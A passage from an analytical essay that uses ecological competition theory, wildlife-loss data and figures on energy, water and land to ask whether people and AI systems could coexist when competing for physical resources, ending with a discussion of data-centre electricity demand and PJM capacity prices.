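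The two groups therefore disagreed less than the difference between 62% and 100% suggests. Both thought the evidence favourable, and Wilson and colleagues limited their claim of strong support to bacteria and plankton. Some later writers have been less careful about that limit. Ryabov and Blasius, for example, cite Miller's critical review as experimental confirmation of the R* rule. In 2012, Brauer and colleagues gave several examples of highly controlled tests with plankton but only one with land plants, Dybzinski and Tilman's.

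### From flasks to large organisms

Few experiments with large organisms last long enough to show which competitor eventually wins. In Huisman's vessels, a cell stayed for less than three days on average, so the population turned over about 20 times in a two-month experiment. Twenty human generations would take about 500 years. Even Dybzinski and Tilman's 11-year experiment may have covered only a few generations of a long-lived prairie grass.

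Rankings among large plants can also change as they grow. *Competition from below for light and nutrients shifts productivity among tropical species* followed trees, palms and large perennial herbs planted together for 13 years. In two cases, a palm growing beneath a taller deciduous tree pushed into its crown and reduced the light the tree could capture. In a third, an evergreen tree and a palm came to use resources in complementary ways, probably by taking up different nutrients. Measurements from the early years alone could easily have led to wrong predictions, and for this reason the study describes extrapolating to large tropical plants as risky.

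The experiments therefore justify high confidence in the R* rule for microbes in steady conditions. For grassland plants competing for nitrogen, moderate confidence seems reasonable, although much of the evidence comes from one reserve and from experiments that Tilman helped to run. For trees and other large organisms, there is too little evidence to predict a winner from measured requirements alone.

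The basic mechanism of exclusion does not depend on an organism's size, but the winner is hard to predict if a competitor changes its behaviour when a rival appears, as the plantain did. People and the companies that build machines can also change their behaviour in response to a rival. The two-resource theory, which we would use to predict whether people and AI with different needs could coexist, relies heavily on supply and consumption rates, the part of the theory that Miller and colleagues found least tested.

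## How growing human resource use affected wild species

The history of wildlife covers far more time than any experiment with large organisms, and it is the only observed case of a population with advanced technology expanding among other species. Over thousands of years, people and their livestock became much more numerous while many wild species declined. The R* rule would explain this history only if people had displaced wild animals by using up food the animals needed, but much of the loss happened in other ways.

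### The share of plant growth that people take

Nearly all land animals depend on plants for food, directly or through their prey. Ecologists measure this supply as net primary production, the carbon that plants add to their tissues each year after using some for their own upkeep. Human appropriation of this growth includes what people harvest and livestock graze, along with crop residues and losses. It also includes the growth lost when people replace natural vegetation with something less productive, such as a car park.

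Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, estimated that people appropriated 19% of the potential plant growth on land in 2020. They used a vegetation model to calculate how much would grow in the current climate if nobody used the land, and combined satellite maps with national statistics on crops, livestock and timber to estimate how much people appropriated.

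| Land use in 2020 | Area (million km²) | Potential growth (billion tonnes of carbon a year) | Amount appropriated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 15.7 | 8.6 | 5.9 | 68% |
| Grazing land | 47.1 | 23.1 | 3.4 | 15% |
| Forestry | 19.9 | 14.5 | 1.6 | 11% |
| Built-up land | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 83% |
| Wilderness | 47.3 | 15.3 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 131.6 | 62.3 | 11.7 | 19% |

The paper gives 20% for built-up land, but this seems to be a mistake, since its own totals work out at 83%.

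About four-fifths of potential growth therefore remains for other species, although much of it is wood and roots that few large animals can eat. The share people take varies by region, from 13% in Russia and Central Asia to 36% in Europe. Potential growth is uncertain because nobody can observe natural growth on land that people already farm. Model estimates of the world total range from about 60 to 78 billion tonnes.

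Crops grew about 10% more than natural vegetation would have on the same land. A wild grazer still lost its habitat when a wheat field replaced it, because the farmer ploughed up the plants the animal ate and kept it away from the wheat.

### Farmland and the weight of mammals

Farmland grew from 21 million square kilometres in 1900 to 50 million in 2000, or about 35% of the Earth's land, according to *Biodiversity can benefit from climate stabilization despite adverse side effects*. Matej and colleagues give a higher estimate of about 63 million for cropland and grazing land together, partly because they include open woodland that livestock might graze.

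Ecologists often compare populations of very different animals by biomass, the total weight of all the individuals. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) reports that humans make up 36% of mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%. The estimate of human biomass is the 2021 population multiplied by an average weight of 50 kilograms. The estimate for wild mammals is much less certain, because researchers had total population estimates for only about 6% of wild land mammal species and used a statistical model for the rest, though that 6% includes most of the heaviest populations.

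The change over time is even harder to estimate. The table gives approximate weights in millions of tonnes.

| Time | Wild land mammals | People, livestock and pets |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | close to 0 |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | close to 0 |
| 1850 | 50 | 200 |
| Today | 20 | 1,050 |

The total mass of wild land mammals fell by about 100 million tonnes, while that of people and their livestock rose by about ten times as much. People therefore greatly increased the supply of food for themselves and their livestock, as well as taking over food that wild mammals had been eating, and wild mammals declined anyway.

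Researchers disagree about several of these numbers. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out that estimates for the distant past depend heavily on assumptions, a caveat many readers have ignored. If wild herbivores used to be more abundant than the table suggests, people have added less to the total weight of mammals, and the weight of wild mammals has fallen further. A rival method based on local population densities puts the present weight of just 158 wild species at 55 million tonnes. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, consider this unreasonably high and note that about 85% of it comes from only ten species. Adding all 55 million tonnes to the existing estimate would still bring wild mammals to only about a tenth of total mammal weight.

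### Which causes did the most harm

Conservation researchers usually sort the causes of wildlife loss into changes in land and sea use, direct exploitation, pollution, climate change and invasive species. Direct exploitation means hunting, fishing and logging. It has little to do with exploitation competition, since a hunter who kills a deer for food is its predator rather than its competitor.

In *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (2022), Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues combined studies comparing the causes of biodiversity loss. Changes in land and sea use were the largest cause worldwide, followed by direct exploitation and pollution. Climate change and invasive species had significantly smaller effects than the top two. In the oceans, however, direct exploitation and climate change did the most harm.

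*The global human impact on biodiversity* (Keck, Peller and colleagues, 2025) compared sites under human pressure with similar, less affected sites. Across 1,139 comparisons, the sites under pressure had about 17% fewer species on average, with an uncertainty range of 7% to 25%. Pollution and habitat change had the strongest effects, though some experiments in the data may have used unusually high levels of pollution, which could have exaggerated its importance. Counting species also misses population declines in species that are still present.

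The Zoological Society of London's Living Planet Index tracks the sizes of animal populations. The 2026 edition covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 vertebrate species and shows an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022, according to Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026). Habitat loss and degradation were the most commonly reported threats, followed by overexploitation, climate change and pollution. The 73% is an average of the changes in each population, so it does not mean that 73% of the animals have disappeared. If a herd of 10 falls to 1 and a herd of 1,000 stays the same, the average decline is 45%, but the total number of animals falls by less than 1%.

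All three assessments rank habitat change first or second, but their rankings of pollution and climate change differ, partly because they measure different things. Bellard, Marino and Courchamp (2022) argue in *Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn’t matter* that such rankings are of little use to conservation and could mislead policymakers. The rankings are also of limited use for testing competition theory, because a category such as land-use change covers several mechanisms.

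### How much of the loss was exploitation competition

Whales are the clearest example of people depleting wild animals without competing with them for food, because whalers killed them directly. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) reports that the total weight of marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to about 40 million today, mainly because of industrial hunting in the mid-20th century. The total for all wild mammals fell from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million over the same period, so marine mammals account for almost two-thirds of the loss.

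Food does not seem to limit many large land mammals either. *Underperformance of African Protected Area Networks* compared the total weight of large mammals in Zambia with what the land could support. The total was 74% below that level in national parks and 94% below it in game management areas, where people may hunt. If the animals had been short of food, their numbers should have been close to the limit. Areas with human settlements had 268 kilograms of wild hoofed animals per square kilometre, compared with 1,755 elsewhere. Hunting is a likely explanation, although disturbance and barriers to movement could contribute.

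Livestock that eat the same grass as wild grazers come closest to the competition in Tilman's equations. Across the world's grazing land, livestock and people gathering wood remove about 8% of potential growth, according to Matej and colleagues' figures. But competition may be severe in some places. In India, they estimated that livestock needed to graze more than the land could supply even at the highest grazing intensity they allowed, so they had to assume that fertiliser made extra grass grow.

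Habitat conversion is harder to classify. It is closer to interference competition, because farmers clear land that other species still occupy and then keep them out. But space can count as a resource, so farmers arguably compete with wild animals by using up land.

People also mostly took the more productive land. Natural vegetation on today's cropland would produce about 550 grams of carbon per square metre a year, compared with about 320 in the remaining wilderness. Many wild animals can live on land too poor to farm, so people did not displace them by being able to survive on fewer resources.

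Exploitation competition in the strict sense therefore seems to explain only a small part of the known losses. This conclusion is tentative because conservation studies rarely measure whether wild animals go hungry on the food that people leave. *Human appropriation of net primary production as driver of change* relates the number of vertebrate species in a landscape to the amount of plant growth remaining after human use. That amount is a useful starting point, but it falls both when people clear land and when livestock eat the grass, so it cannot separate the two effects on its own. If machines ever displaced people in a similar way, the main danger would probably be loss of land or harm from industry, and it would not depend on machines being able to subsist on less than people can.

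### What fossil fuels added

Coal, oil and gas are an exclusive resource, like the insects in the earlier two-resource example, because people can use their energy and wild animals cannot. People can use these fuels to grow more food. Our World in Data attributes the enormous growth in the total weight of people and livestock to fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, more productive crops and land clearance. Fuel also let people clear forests faster, transport food from distant farms and hunt whales across oceans.

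Humans use very large amounts of energy compared with wild animals. The Weizmann Institute of Science estimates that a single airline burns as much energy as all wild birds combined, and that a large power station produces as much power as all wild land mammals use to move around.

However, the decline began before fossil fuels were widely used. According to the table above, wild land mammals had already lost about 70 of the 100 million tonnes by 1850, when most of the world still relied on wood, muscle, wind and water. The institute's rounded totals suggest a smaller loss by then, about 50 million tonnes, or half. The decline sped up after 1850. Wild land mammals lost at least 60% of their remaining weight in about 170 years, roughly the same proportion they had lost over the previous 100,000 years.

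Fossil fuels also reduced some demands on the land, as coal replaced firewood and tractors replaced horses and oxen that needed pasture. But people mostly used the extra energy to expand, and their use of land kept growing.

### Land spared by higher yields

In 1900, the world had about 1.3 hectares of farmland per person. By 2000 it had about 0.8, because farmers produced more on each hectare. At 1.3 hectares per person, the population of 2000 would have needed about 78 million square kilometres, 28 million more than farmers used.

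This calculation probably overstates how much land higher yields saved. Higher yields reduced the land each person needed, but without them food would have been scarcer and the population might not have grown from 1.65 billion to more than 6 billion.

A comparison between continents avoids part of this problem. According to Matej and colleagues' figures, natural vegetation would grow about equally well per square kilometre on Asian and African cropland. Yet the harvest per square kilometre in Asia is about 2.4 times as large. At African yields, Asian farmers would need about 12 million square kilometres, rather than 4.9 million, to produce the same harvest. Their higher yields come partly from irrigation, fertiliser and pesticides, which can harm wildlife on and around the farms. Higher yields therefore help wild species only if people leave the spared land alone and the pollution does not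 cancel out the benefit.

### Survivors and recoveries

About half of the wild populations in the Living Planet Index are stable or growing. Deer and boars make up almost half the weight of all wild land mammals, according to another Our World in Data analysis, and some of their species do well in farmland and suburbs. Animals that people keep have done even better, at least in numbers, and the world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals.

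Some species have also recovered after people stopped killing them or protected their habitat. The number of wild tigers rose from about 3,200 in 2010 to roughly 5,700 in 2025, Scripps News reports. Green sea turtles are no longer classed as endangered, after people spent decades protecting nesting beaches, reducing artificial light along coasts and using fishing gear that lets turtles escape. Atlantic and Pacific bluefin tuna are no longer overfished. European bison disappeared from the wild in 1927, but breeding and reintroduction had brought their number to 6,800 by 2020, according to AFP's *Wildlife populations plunge 73% since 1970* (2024).

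These recoveries happened while human resource use continued to grow. They suggest that these species were not rare for lack of food, since protection from hunters or fishing nets would otherwise have made little difference. They also show that law can stop a dominant population from eliminating weaker ones. But recovery under protection can be slow, and great whales have recovered only partially in the 40 years since the ban on commercial whaling.

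Protected areas tend to have more wildlife. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* estimates that the weight of medium-sized and large mammals at sites in this dry forest region of Brazil has fallen by 77% on average, and that the sites with the most remaining mammals coincide with existing protected areas. Governments may have chosen places where wildlife was already abundant, so the difference may not be entirely due to protection.

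Tigers and turtles gained protection because enough people cared whether they survived. People have also kept some ecosystems intact because they need the water, pollination and stable climate these provide. A dominant population that neither valued nor needed other species would have had less reason to protect them. Whether advanced AI would value humans is a separate question.

### One history, many different species

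Ecologists cannot rerun human history without coal or farming in the way that they can repeat a chemostat experiment with more silicate or a different alga. Hunting, land clearance, population and the use of new technology increased during many of the same periods, so their effects are hard to separate. Comparing regions helps, but the regions are not independent replicates because trade, migration and a shared climate connect them.

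The species also needed very different resources, and people affected whales, tigers and antelopes in different ways. In the Caatinga, large mammals suffered much more than small ones. African elephants alone weighed about as much in 1850 as all 5,000 species of wild land mammals do today, so the totals mostly reflect what happened to a few large species. Like elephants, humans are large and slow to reproduce, but elephants could not own land, outlaw hunting or control the size of the human population.

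## What people and AI systems physically need

AI systems run on electricity and do not eat, so they do not share a food supply with people as livestock do with wild grazers. The factories that make their chips use pure silicon and helium, which people do not need to stay alive. Any competition between people and AI would therefore be over the land, energy, water and metals that both use.

In the table, "AI systems" means the running hardware and the mines, factories and power plants that sustain it, but not the people who work in them.

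| Item | Do people need it? | Do AI systems need it? | Is there a substitute? | What happens to it in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Yes, as food, and as fuel and electricity for most of modern life | Yes, mainly as electricity | Not for energy itself, but it can come from many sources | Turns into heat and cannot do the same work again |
| Land | Yes, mostly to grow food | Yes, mostly for power supply and mines | Partly: higher yields, compact power plants | Reusable unless damaged |
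| Fresh water | Yes, to drink and to grow crops | Often, for cooling, power stations and chip factories | None for drinking; dry cooling for data centres | Some evaporates and returns as rain, often elsewhere |
| Oxygen | Yes | Only to burn fuel and for some industrial steps | None for people; solar, wind or nuclear power for machines | Plants and algae renew it |
| Tolerable temperature | Yes, within narrow limits | Yes, within wider limits | Heating and cooling equipment | Not used up |
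| Food crops | Yes | No | Very few | Eaten, then regrown |
| Metals | Traces in food, and much more in tools and buildings | Yes | Often another metal | Recyclable, with losses |
| Purified silicon | No | Yes, for chips and most solar panels | Few at present | Recoverable, but needs purifying again |
| Helium | No, although some medical scanners use it | Yes, in chip factories | Other gases for some steps | Escapes unless captured |
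| Other process chemicals | No | Yes | Depends on the chemical | Some recyclable, some break down |

### Energy as food and as electricity

An adult who eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day uses roughly 100 watts. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts humanity's total energy use at about 20 trillion watts. That averages 2.5 kilowatts for each of 8.1 billion people, or 25 times what the body uses, though many people live on only a small fraction of that average.

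An accelerator, the type of chip that does most AI computation, uses more power than a human body. TechRadar gives 1,400 watts for Blackwell Ultra, a current NVIDIA accelerator. Accelerators also need ordinary processors, memory and switches around them. A datasheet for one complete rack, *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026), lists 132 to 140 kilowatts for 72 accelerators. Lenovo gives 136 kilowatts for its version, or about 1.9 kilowatts per accelerator with the supporting equipment included. Liquid carries away 118 kilowatts of the heat, and air carries away the other 18.

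The research group Epoch AI estimates that at peak operation, other computing equipment adds 14% to this, and that cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 40% to the new total. One accelerator with its cooling therefore needs about 3 kilowatts at full load, as much as 30 human bodies. Epoch AI based its percentages largely on the specifications of an earlier rack, so real buildings will differ. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, the next-generation Rubin accelerator draws 2.3 kilowatts, which would bring the total to around 5 kilowatts with the same overheads.

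Three kilowatts is also slightly more than the average person's entire energy use, but that average includes the heat that power stations lose when they burn fuel, whereas the accelerator's figure covers only electricity. If that electricity came from coal or gas, the fuel would contain roughly twice as much energy as the electricity.

People and machines also differ in the forms of energy they can use. The body can use only the chemical energy in food. Machines can use electricity generated from sunlight, wind, uranium, gas, falling water or even burned crops, so they can use nearly every energy source that people use. Companies can grow edible bacteria on hydrogen made with electricity, which means electricity can replace some farmland, but production is still tiny.

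### Water, air and temperature

A person drinks two or three litres of water a day, and nothing can replace it. Washing, cooking and sanitation take tens of litres more, and growing a day's food takes a few thousand, much of it rain.

Data centres use water mainly to get rid of heat. In evaporative cooling, some of the water turns to vapour and carries heat away. In closed-loop dry cooling, the same liquid circulates between the servers and outdoor radiators. *A Review of Thermal Management in Modern Data Centres* (2026) compares reported water use across 83 entries. It gives up to 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing electricity for evaporative systems and essentially none for dry ones. The review has not yet been peer reviewed, and most of its figures come from companies and the trade press.

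At full load, an accelerator and the equipment around it use about 52 kilowatt-hours a day before cooling, so their water use can range from almost zero to 130 litres a day. According to TechRadar, Amazon's data centres used 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour in 2025 and Google's used 1.15. At those rates, the same equipment would use about 6 litres a day at Amazon and 60 at Google. Comparisons between companies are rough because some count all the water they withdraw and others count only the part they lose. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* explains this difference and ranks Amazon's water use the lowest among companies that publish figures. Amazon paid for that research, although the researchers say they worked independently.

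The same review notes that using water on site often reduces the power needed for cooling, so saving water can increase electricity use. But Uptime Institute's *Dry cooling energy performance can rival evaporative cooling* (2026), based on a sample of working data centres, found that dry systems can match or beat evaporative ones, and that design and operation matter more than the type of system. Dry cooling is harder in hot climates, where the outside air is closer in temperature to the equipment. Even so, engineers can design a data centre to run on almost no water, while people will always need some.

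AI still uses water when its data centers are dry-cooled. *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (Salata Institute, 2026) describes research by Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici that separates water used for cooling from water used to generate electricity. Many coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate water, while solar panels and wind turbines need very little. Chip factories also wash silicon in large amounts of extremely pure water.

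An adult breathes in about 0.8 kilograms of oxygen a day. Electronics don't need any, and oxygen slowly corrodes some of their parts. Gas turbines and steelworks use oxygen, but the atmosphere holds so much that burning all known fossil fuel reserves would remove well under 1% of it. So although oxygen is essential for people, competition is very unlikely to make it limiting.

*The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* gives the best conditions inside a data centre as 18 to 27°C and 40% to 60% humidity, much like a comfortable office. Those limits apply to the air around the servers and are not fixed. Amazon has raised its equipment's operating temperatures, and liquid cooling works with warmer coolant than air cooling. A human body has to stay within a few degrees of 37°C, so machines could tolerate places, and perhaps a climate, that people could not.

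### Metals, silicon and helium

The human body contains about 4 grams of iron and a tenth of a gram of copper, which it gets from food. People use far more metal in wiring, pipes, vehicles and buildings. AI systems need copper, aluminium, steel, tin and small amounts of rarer metals. Much of this metal, by weight, is in power plants and transmission lines. Recyclers can recover most of the metal in worn-out equipment, but they lose some, especially metals spread thinly across many small components. Aluminium can replace copper in many cables.

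Silicon is the second most common element in the Earth's crust, so nobody will run out of it. The equipment and electricity needed to purify it are scarce, because chip makers can tolerate at most about one foreign atom in a billion. Helium is less common than silicon and comes mostly from natural gas fields. Chip factories use it to cool silicon wafers and flush out other gases, and they can capture and reuse part of it. Any that escapes mixes into the air, where it is too dilute to recover cheaply, and eventually leaks into space. Chip factories also depend on special laser gases, fluorine compounds and light-sensitive coatings.

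A shortage of silicon or helium could protect people as the chip shortage did in the earlier two-resource example. It might slow AI's growth for years, but it probably would not stop it permanently, because manufacturers could build more purification plants, recycle more helium and change their methods.

### One hectare under crops or solar panels

The world had 0.19 hectares of cropland per person in 2023, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025). An average hectare of cropland therefore feeds about five people. A hectare is 10,000 square metres, somewhat larger than a football pitch.

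Cropland could feed more people if they ate all the crops themselves. *Only half of calories produced on croplands are available for human consumption*, by the American climate organisation Project Drawdown, describes a study of 50 crops in 2020. Nearly 40% of the calories went to livestock, which turned only a small part of them into meat, milk and eggs. According to the group's *We could feed 14.5 billion with today’s cropland. Why aren’t we?*, people eat 45% of the calories directly and get 5% through animals, while half are lost to feed conversion, biofuels and other uses. Feeding 14.5 billion people from 1.6 billion hectares would mean feeding about nine people per hectare.

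Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, measured large American solar plants. Each hectare produced about 1.10 gigawatt-hours a year with fixed panels and 0.97 with panels that turn to follow the sun, which must be spaced further apart. Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is 126 and 111 kilowatts per hectare.

| Use of one hectare | What it supports |
|---|---|
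| Crops, as people use them today | about 5 people |
| Crops, all eaten directly | about 9 people |
| Panels that follow the sun | about 37 accelerators |
| Fixed panels | about 42 accelerators |

The cropland that feeds one person could therefore power about seven accelerators if it were covered with panels that follow the sun.

The calculation for people assumes average crops and yields, and counts food but not housing, fuel or other needs. It also leaves out pasture, which covers twice as much land as crops. With pasture included, a hectare of farmland supports fewer than two people. The figure of nine people counts only calories, but people also need protein and vitamins.

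The calculation for accelerators assumes American sunshine, panels like those installed up to 2019, and 3 kilowatts per accelerator. It also assumes that batteries supply power at night and in winter without losses. If batteries and power lines lost a fifth of the electricity, the hectare would run about 30 accelerators instead of 37. However, Epoch AI reports that large AI data centres typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, and at 70% the hectare could run about 53. Neither figure includes the land and energy needed to make the panels, batteries and chips.

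A hectare of solar panels produces far more usable energy than a hectare of crops. The crops feed nine people, which amounts to roughly 1 kilowatt, while the panels supply over 110 kilowatts. Photosynthesis stores only a small share of sunlight, and much of what a plant stores ends up in leaves, stems and roots that people do not eat.

Solar panels would benefit people too. Supplying the 2.5 kilowatts that the average person uses would take about 220 square metres of panels, less than an eighth of the cropland needed to feed that person. People therefore need land mostly for food.

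AI does not have to use farmland. Solar panels can go on roofs and in deserts, while crops need soil and water. Gas and nuclear plants need much less land than solar panels to produce the same power. The computers themselves take up almost no room. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 accelerators covers about half a square metre. A shortage of farmland would be more likely if AI relied mainly on solar power and developers found farmland cheaper or easier to build on than other sites.

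### Brains and chips

Roughly comparing how much thinking the land supports when used for people or for accelerators requires an estimate of how much computation a brain does on its about 20 watts. Counting people and accelerators is not enough, because one accelerator is not equivalent to one person. Researchers usually express the brain's computation in floating-point operations per second, where an operation is an addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

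Sharma gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second and uses 10¹⁶ as a central value. The low end counts only signals crossing the connections between nerve cells, while higher estimates add other processes within and around the cells. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) considered four methods and consulted more than 30 experts. In his summary for the research funder Open Philanthropy, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain at the tasks it performs.

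Simulating a brain in detail would take much more computing power. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of 10¹⁸ FLOPS for a network of simplified nerve cells, 10²² for the cells' electrical behaviour and 10²⁵ for their chemistry. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the simulation is meant to reproduce, since a computer may not need to copy a cell's chemistry to do what the cell does.

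Sharma assumes that current AI hardware achieves about 10¹² operations per joule in real use, well below the manufacturers' peak figures. The table applies this efficiency to the lower estimates and to the hectare of sun-tracking panels.

| Assumed operations per second in one brain | Power needed by chips | Brain equivalents per hectare of panels |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 kilowatt | 111 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 kilowatts | 11 |
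| 10¹⁷ | 100 kilowatts | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 kilowatts | 0.1 |

On Sharma's range, a brain is between 50 and 5,000 times as energy-efficient as the chips. At the central value of 500, a hectare of solar panels supports about as many brain equivalents as a hectare of crops supports people, because the body uses about five times as much energy as the brain alone, and panels provide about a hundred times as much energy as crops. More efficient chips would favour panels, and a higher estimate of the brain's computation would favour crops.

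Comparing computers with brains by number of operations can easily mislead, because equal numbers do not mean equal abilities. The right software might do a task with far fewer operations than a brain uses, and without suitable software even an enormous number would achieve nothing. Sharma treats the brain equivalent as a rough yardstick and does not claim that this number of operations amounts to a mind.

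### Why AI has no simple R*

R* does not depend on how much each individual consumes, so we cannot tell from an accelerator's 3 kilowatts whether AI or people could persist at a lower availability of electricity. The loss rate is the easiest part of R* to estimate. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI servers last five years on average, so about a fifth need replacing each year, while fewer than 1% of people die each year. Smith and colleagues also test an average of four years, because some experts report lifetimes of only one to three years in certain uses, although other servers run for longer than five.

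If AI capacity could grow by at most 100% a year before losses, r would be 1. With a loss rate of 0.2, R* would be 0.25K, where K is the electricity availability that allows half of that growth. Shortening the average life to four years would raise the loss rate to 0.25 and R* to 0.33K, an increase of a third. But nobody knows K, because nobody has observed how quickly AI capacity grows at different levels of electricity scarcity. The loss rate is also partly a choice, since owners often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same power.

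R* changes as efficiency improves. If we define an AI individual as a fixed amount of computing capacity, as Lo and Zhao do, it needs less electricity with each generation of chips. NVIDIA claims that its new Vera Rubin racks can train AI models with a quarter as many accelerators as its Blackwell racks. Each new chip draws roughly twice as much power, so if the claim holds and training takes equally long, the same work would need about half the electricity. Physics allows at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ irreversible bit changes per joule. One operation involves many bit changes, so this figure is not directly comparable to Sharma's 10¹², but it suggests that today's chips are far from the limit.

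Human needs also change. Cropland per person fell by about a fifth between 2001 and 2023, but no technology is likely to reduce by much the 100 watts that a human body uses.

Most AI hardware can also be switched off completely and will work again when the power returns. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server still draws 20% of its rated power, which is almost 400 watts per accelerator, or nearly as much as four human bodies use. A server that is switched off draws none. A person dies within days without water and usually within weeks or months without food. Machines are more like plants whose seeds survive a drought in the soil, although chips in storage become outdated, and buildings and power lines decay without maintenance. An interruption in supply that killed many people might only pause AI, so comparing only the average electricity each side needs would miss an important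 difference.

Replacing the hardware also takes resources. Suppose, for illustration, that making an accelerator, together with its share of the building and power plant, takes 20,000 kilowatt-hours. Spread over five years, this adds about 0.5 kilowatts to the accelerator's 3 kilowatts. If the hardware lasted half as long, the addition would be about 0.9 kilowatts. A real calculation would also have to include the factories that make the factory equipment, the mines that supply them and the vehicles that move goods between them. The result would depend heavily on how much of this supply chain we counted, and the limiting input might be something other than electricity.

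### Human workers and a self-sustaining machine economy

An account of what AI systems need today also has to include the human workers they depend on. These workers need food, drinking water and oxygen, so AI indirectly needs them too. Human labour is much like an essential resource for AI, because no amount of electricity can substitute for it.

This dependence protects the industry's own workers most, and they are a small share of the world's population. People whose work AI does not need could lose land or electricity without slowing AI's growth.

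In a self-sustaining machine economy, robots would do the mining, manufacturing, building and repairs. This economy would not need crops or breathable air. Its other needs might be lower than those of today's industry, because it would have no workers to house and feed, or higher, because the robots would need metal, energy and spare parts. Nobody has measured what such an economy would consume, because none has been built.

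Such an economy also could not be as small as a population of algae. A single diatom cell can make another, given light and nutrients, but an accelerator cannot make anything physical. Producing another accelerator takes a whole set of mines, refineries, power plants and chip factories, which are among the most complex factories ever built. Below some minimum size, the machines would wear out faster than they could be replaced, however much electricity was available. This is similar to what ecologists call an Allee effect, in which a population shrinks when it has too few members. If the minimum size were large, a machine economy would depend on human help for longer and would be easy to disrupt at first. Once it had grown well past that size, its persistence would depend on the supply of resources.

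## Competition for power, chips, water and land in 2025 and 2026

Companies that build AI data centres already compete with other buyers for electricity, chips, water and land. They serve human customers, so this competition is between human uses of these resources rather than between people and a separate AI population. It can still show which resources would come under pressure first if AI kept growing. An input limits AI if companies would build faster with more of it. Prices, waiting times and stocks give some indication of which inputs are limiting, who goes without during shortages, and how long producers take to catch up.

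### Data centres in the world's electricity supply

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) projects about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. A year earlier, the IEA's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres* had projected 945 TWh, so the forecast barely changed despite a surge in investment. The agency expects equipment shortages to hold back growth until 2030. Its later *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects 1,000 TWh, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

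These totals include the data centres that handle email, films and banking. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to more than triple between 2025 and 2030, to around 465 TWh, which implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025. That was about 0.5% of the 28,600 TWh the world used that year, compared with 1.7% for all data centres.

World electricity supply is growing much faster than data centres are using it up. Down To Earth's *Global power demand to grow 3.6% in 2026 as renewables overtake coal* (2026) reports an IEA forecast that world consumption will rise by 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027, more than four times what all data centres used in 2025. Solar panels alone should generate about 600 TWh more in 2026 than in 2025. AI is therefore not causing a worldwide electricity shortage, but a region can run short if data centres are built faster than power stations and transmission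 lines.

### Capacity prices in the PJM region

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, D.C., including the cluster of data centres in northern Virginia. It holds auctions in which power station owners promise to be available when demand peaks. The auction price, in dollars per megawatt of capacity per day, reflects how scarce PJM expects capacity to be. In 2024 the price jumped from $29 to $270, according to Charles River Associates' *PJM capacity prices reach historic highs* (2024). PJM then set a cap in coordination with state governors and the federal regulator, and the price reached the cap in each of the next three auctions.

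The table's prices come from OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*, its new capacity figures from Power Magazine, and its shortfalls from PJM (2026).

| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt-day | New or upgraded capacity bought | Shortfall across the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | $329 | 2,668 megawatts | none |
| 2027/28 | $333 | 774 megawatts | about 6,500 megawatts |
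| 2028/29 | $325 | 525 megawatts | 6,831 megawatts |

The auction price was about 11 times its level before 2024, yet each auction attracted less new capacity than the one before. S&P Global's *Grid operator PJM juggles reforms as power auction results hit price cap* (2026) reports that the price reached the maximum allowed and still didn't bring in enough capacity. The cap presumably weakened the incentive to build. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that a shortage of gas turbines and difficulties with permits, financing and regulation were also slowing projects.

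Other customers bear much of the cost. The latest auction cost $16.4 billion. At $29, the same capacity would have cost about $1.5 billion, which is roughly $15 billion a year less, or $220 for each person in the region. *Continued High PJM Prices Show Need to Better Manage Data Center Load*, from the environmental group NRDC, treats the full $16.4 billion as a bill for homes and businesses. PJM points out that some customers are protected because their suppliers own power stations or have separate contracts. According to an estimate in Utility Dive, the monthly charge for an industrial customer using 10 megawatts will probably rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028. Everyone also faces a greater risk of power cuts, because PJM bought less capacity than it needs to meet its standard of no more than one shortage in ten years.

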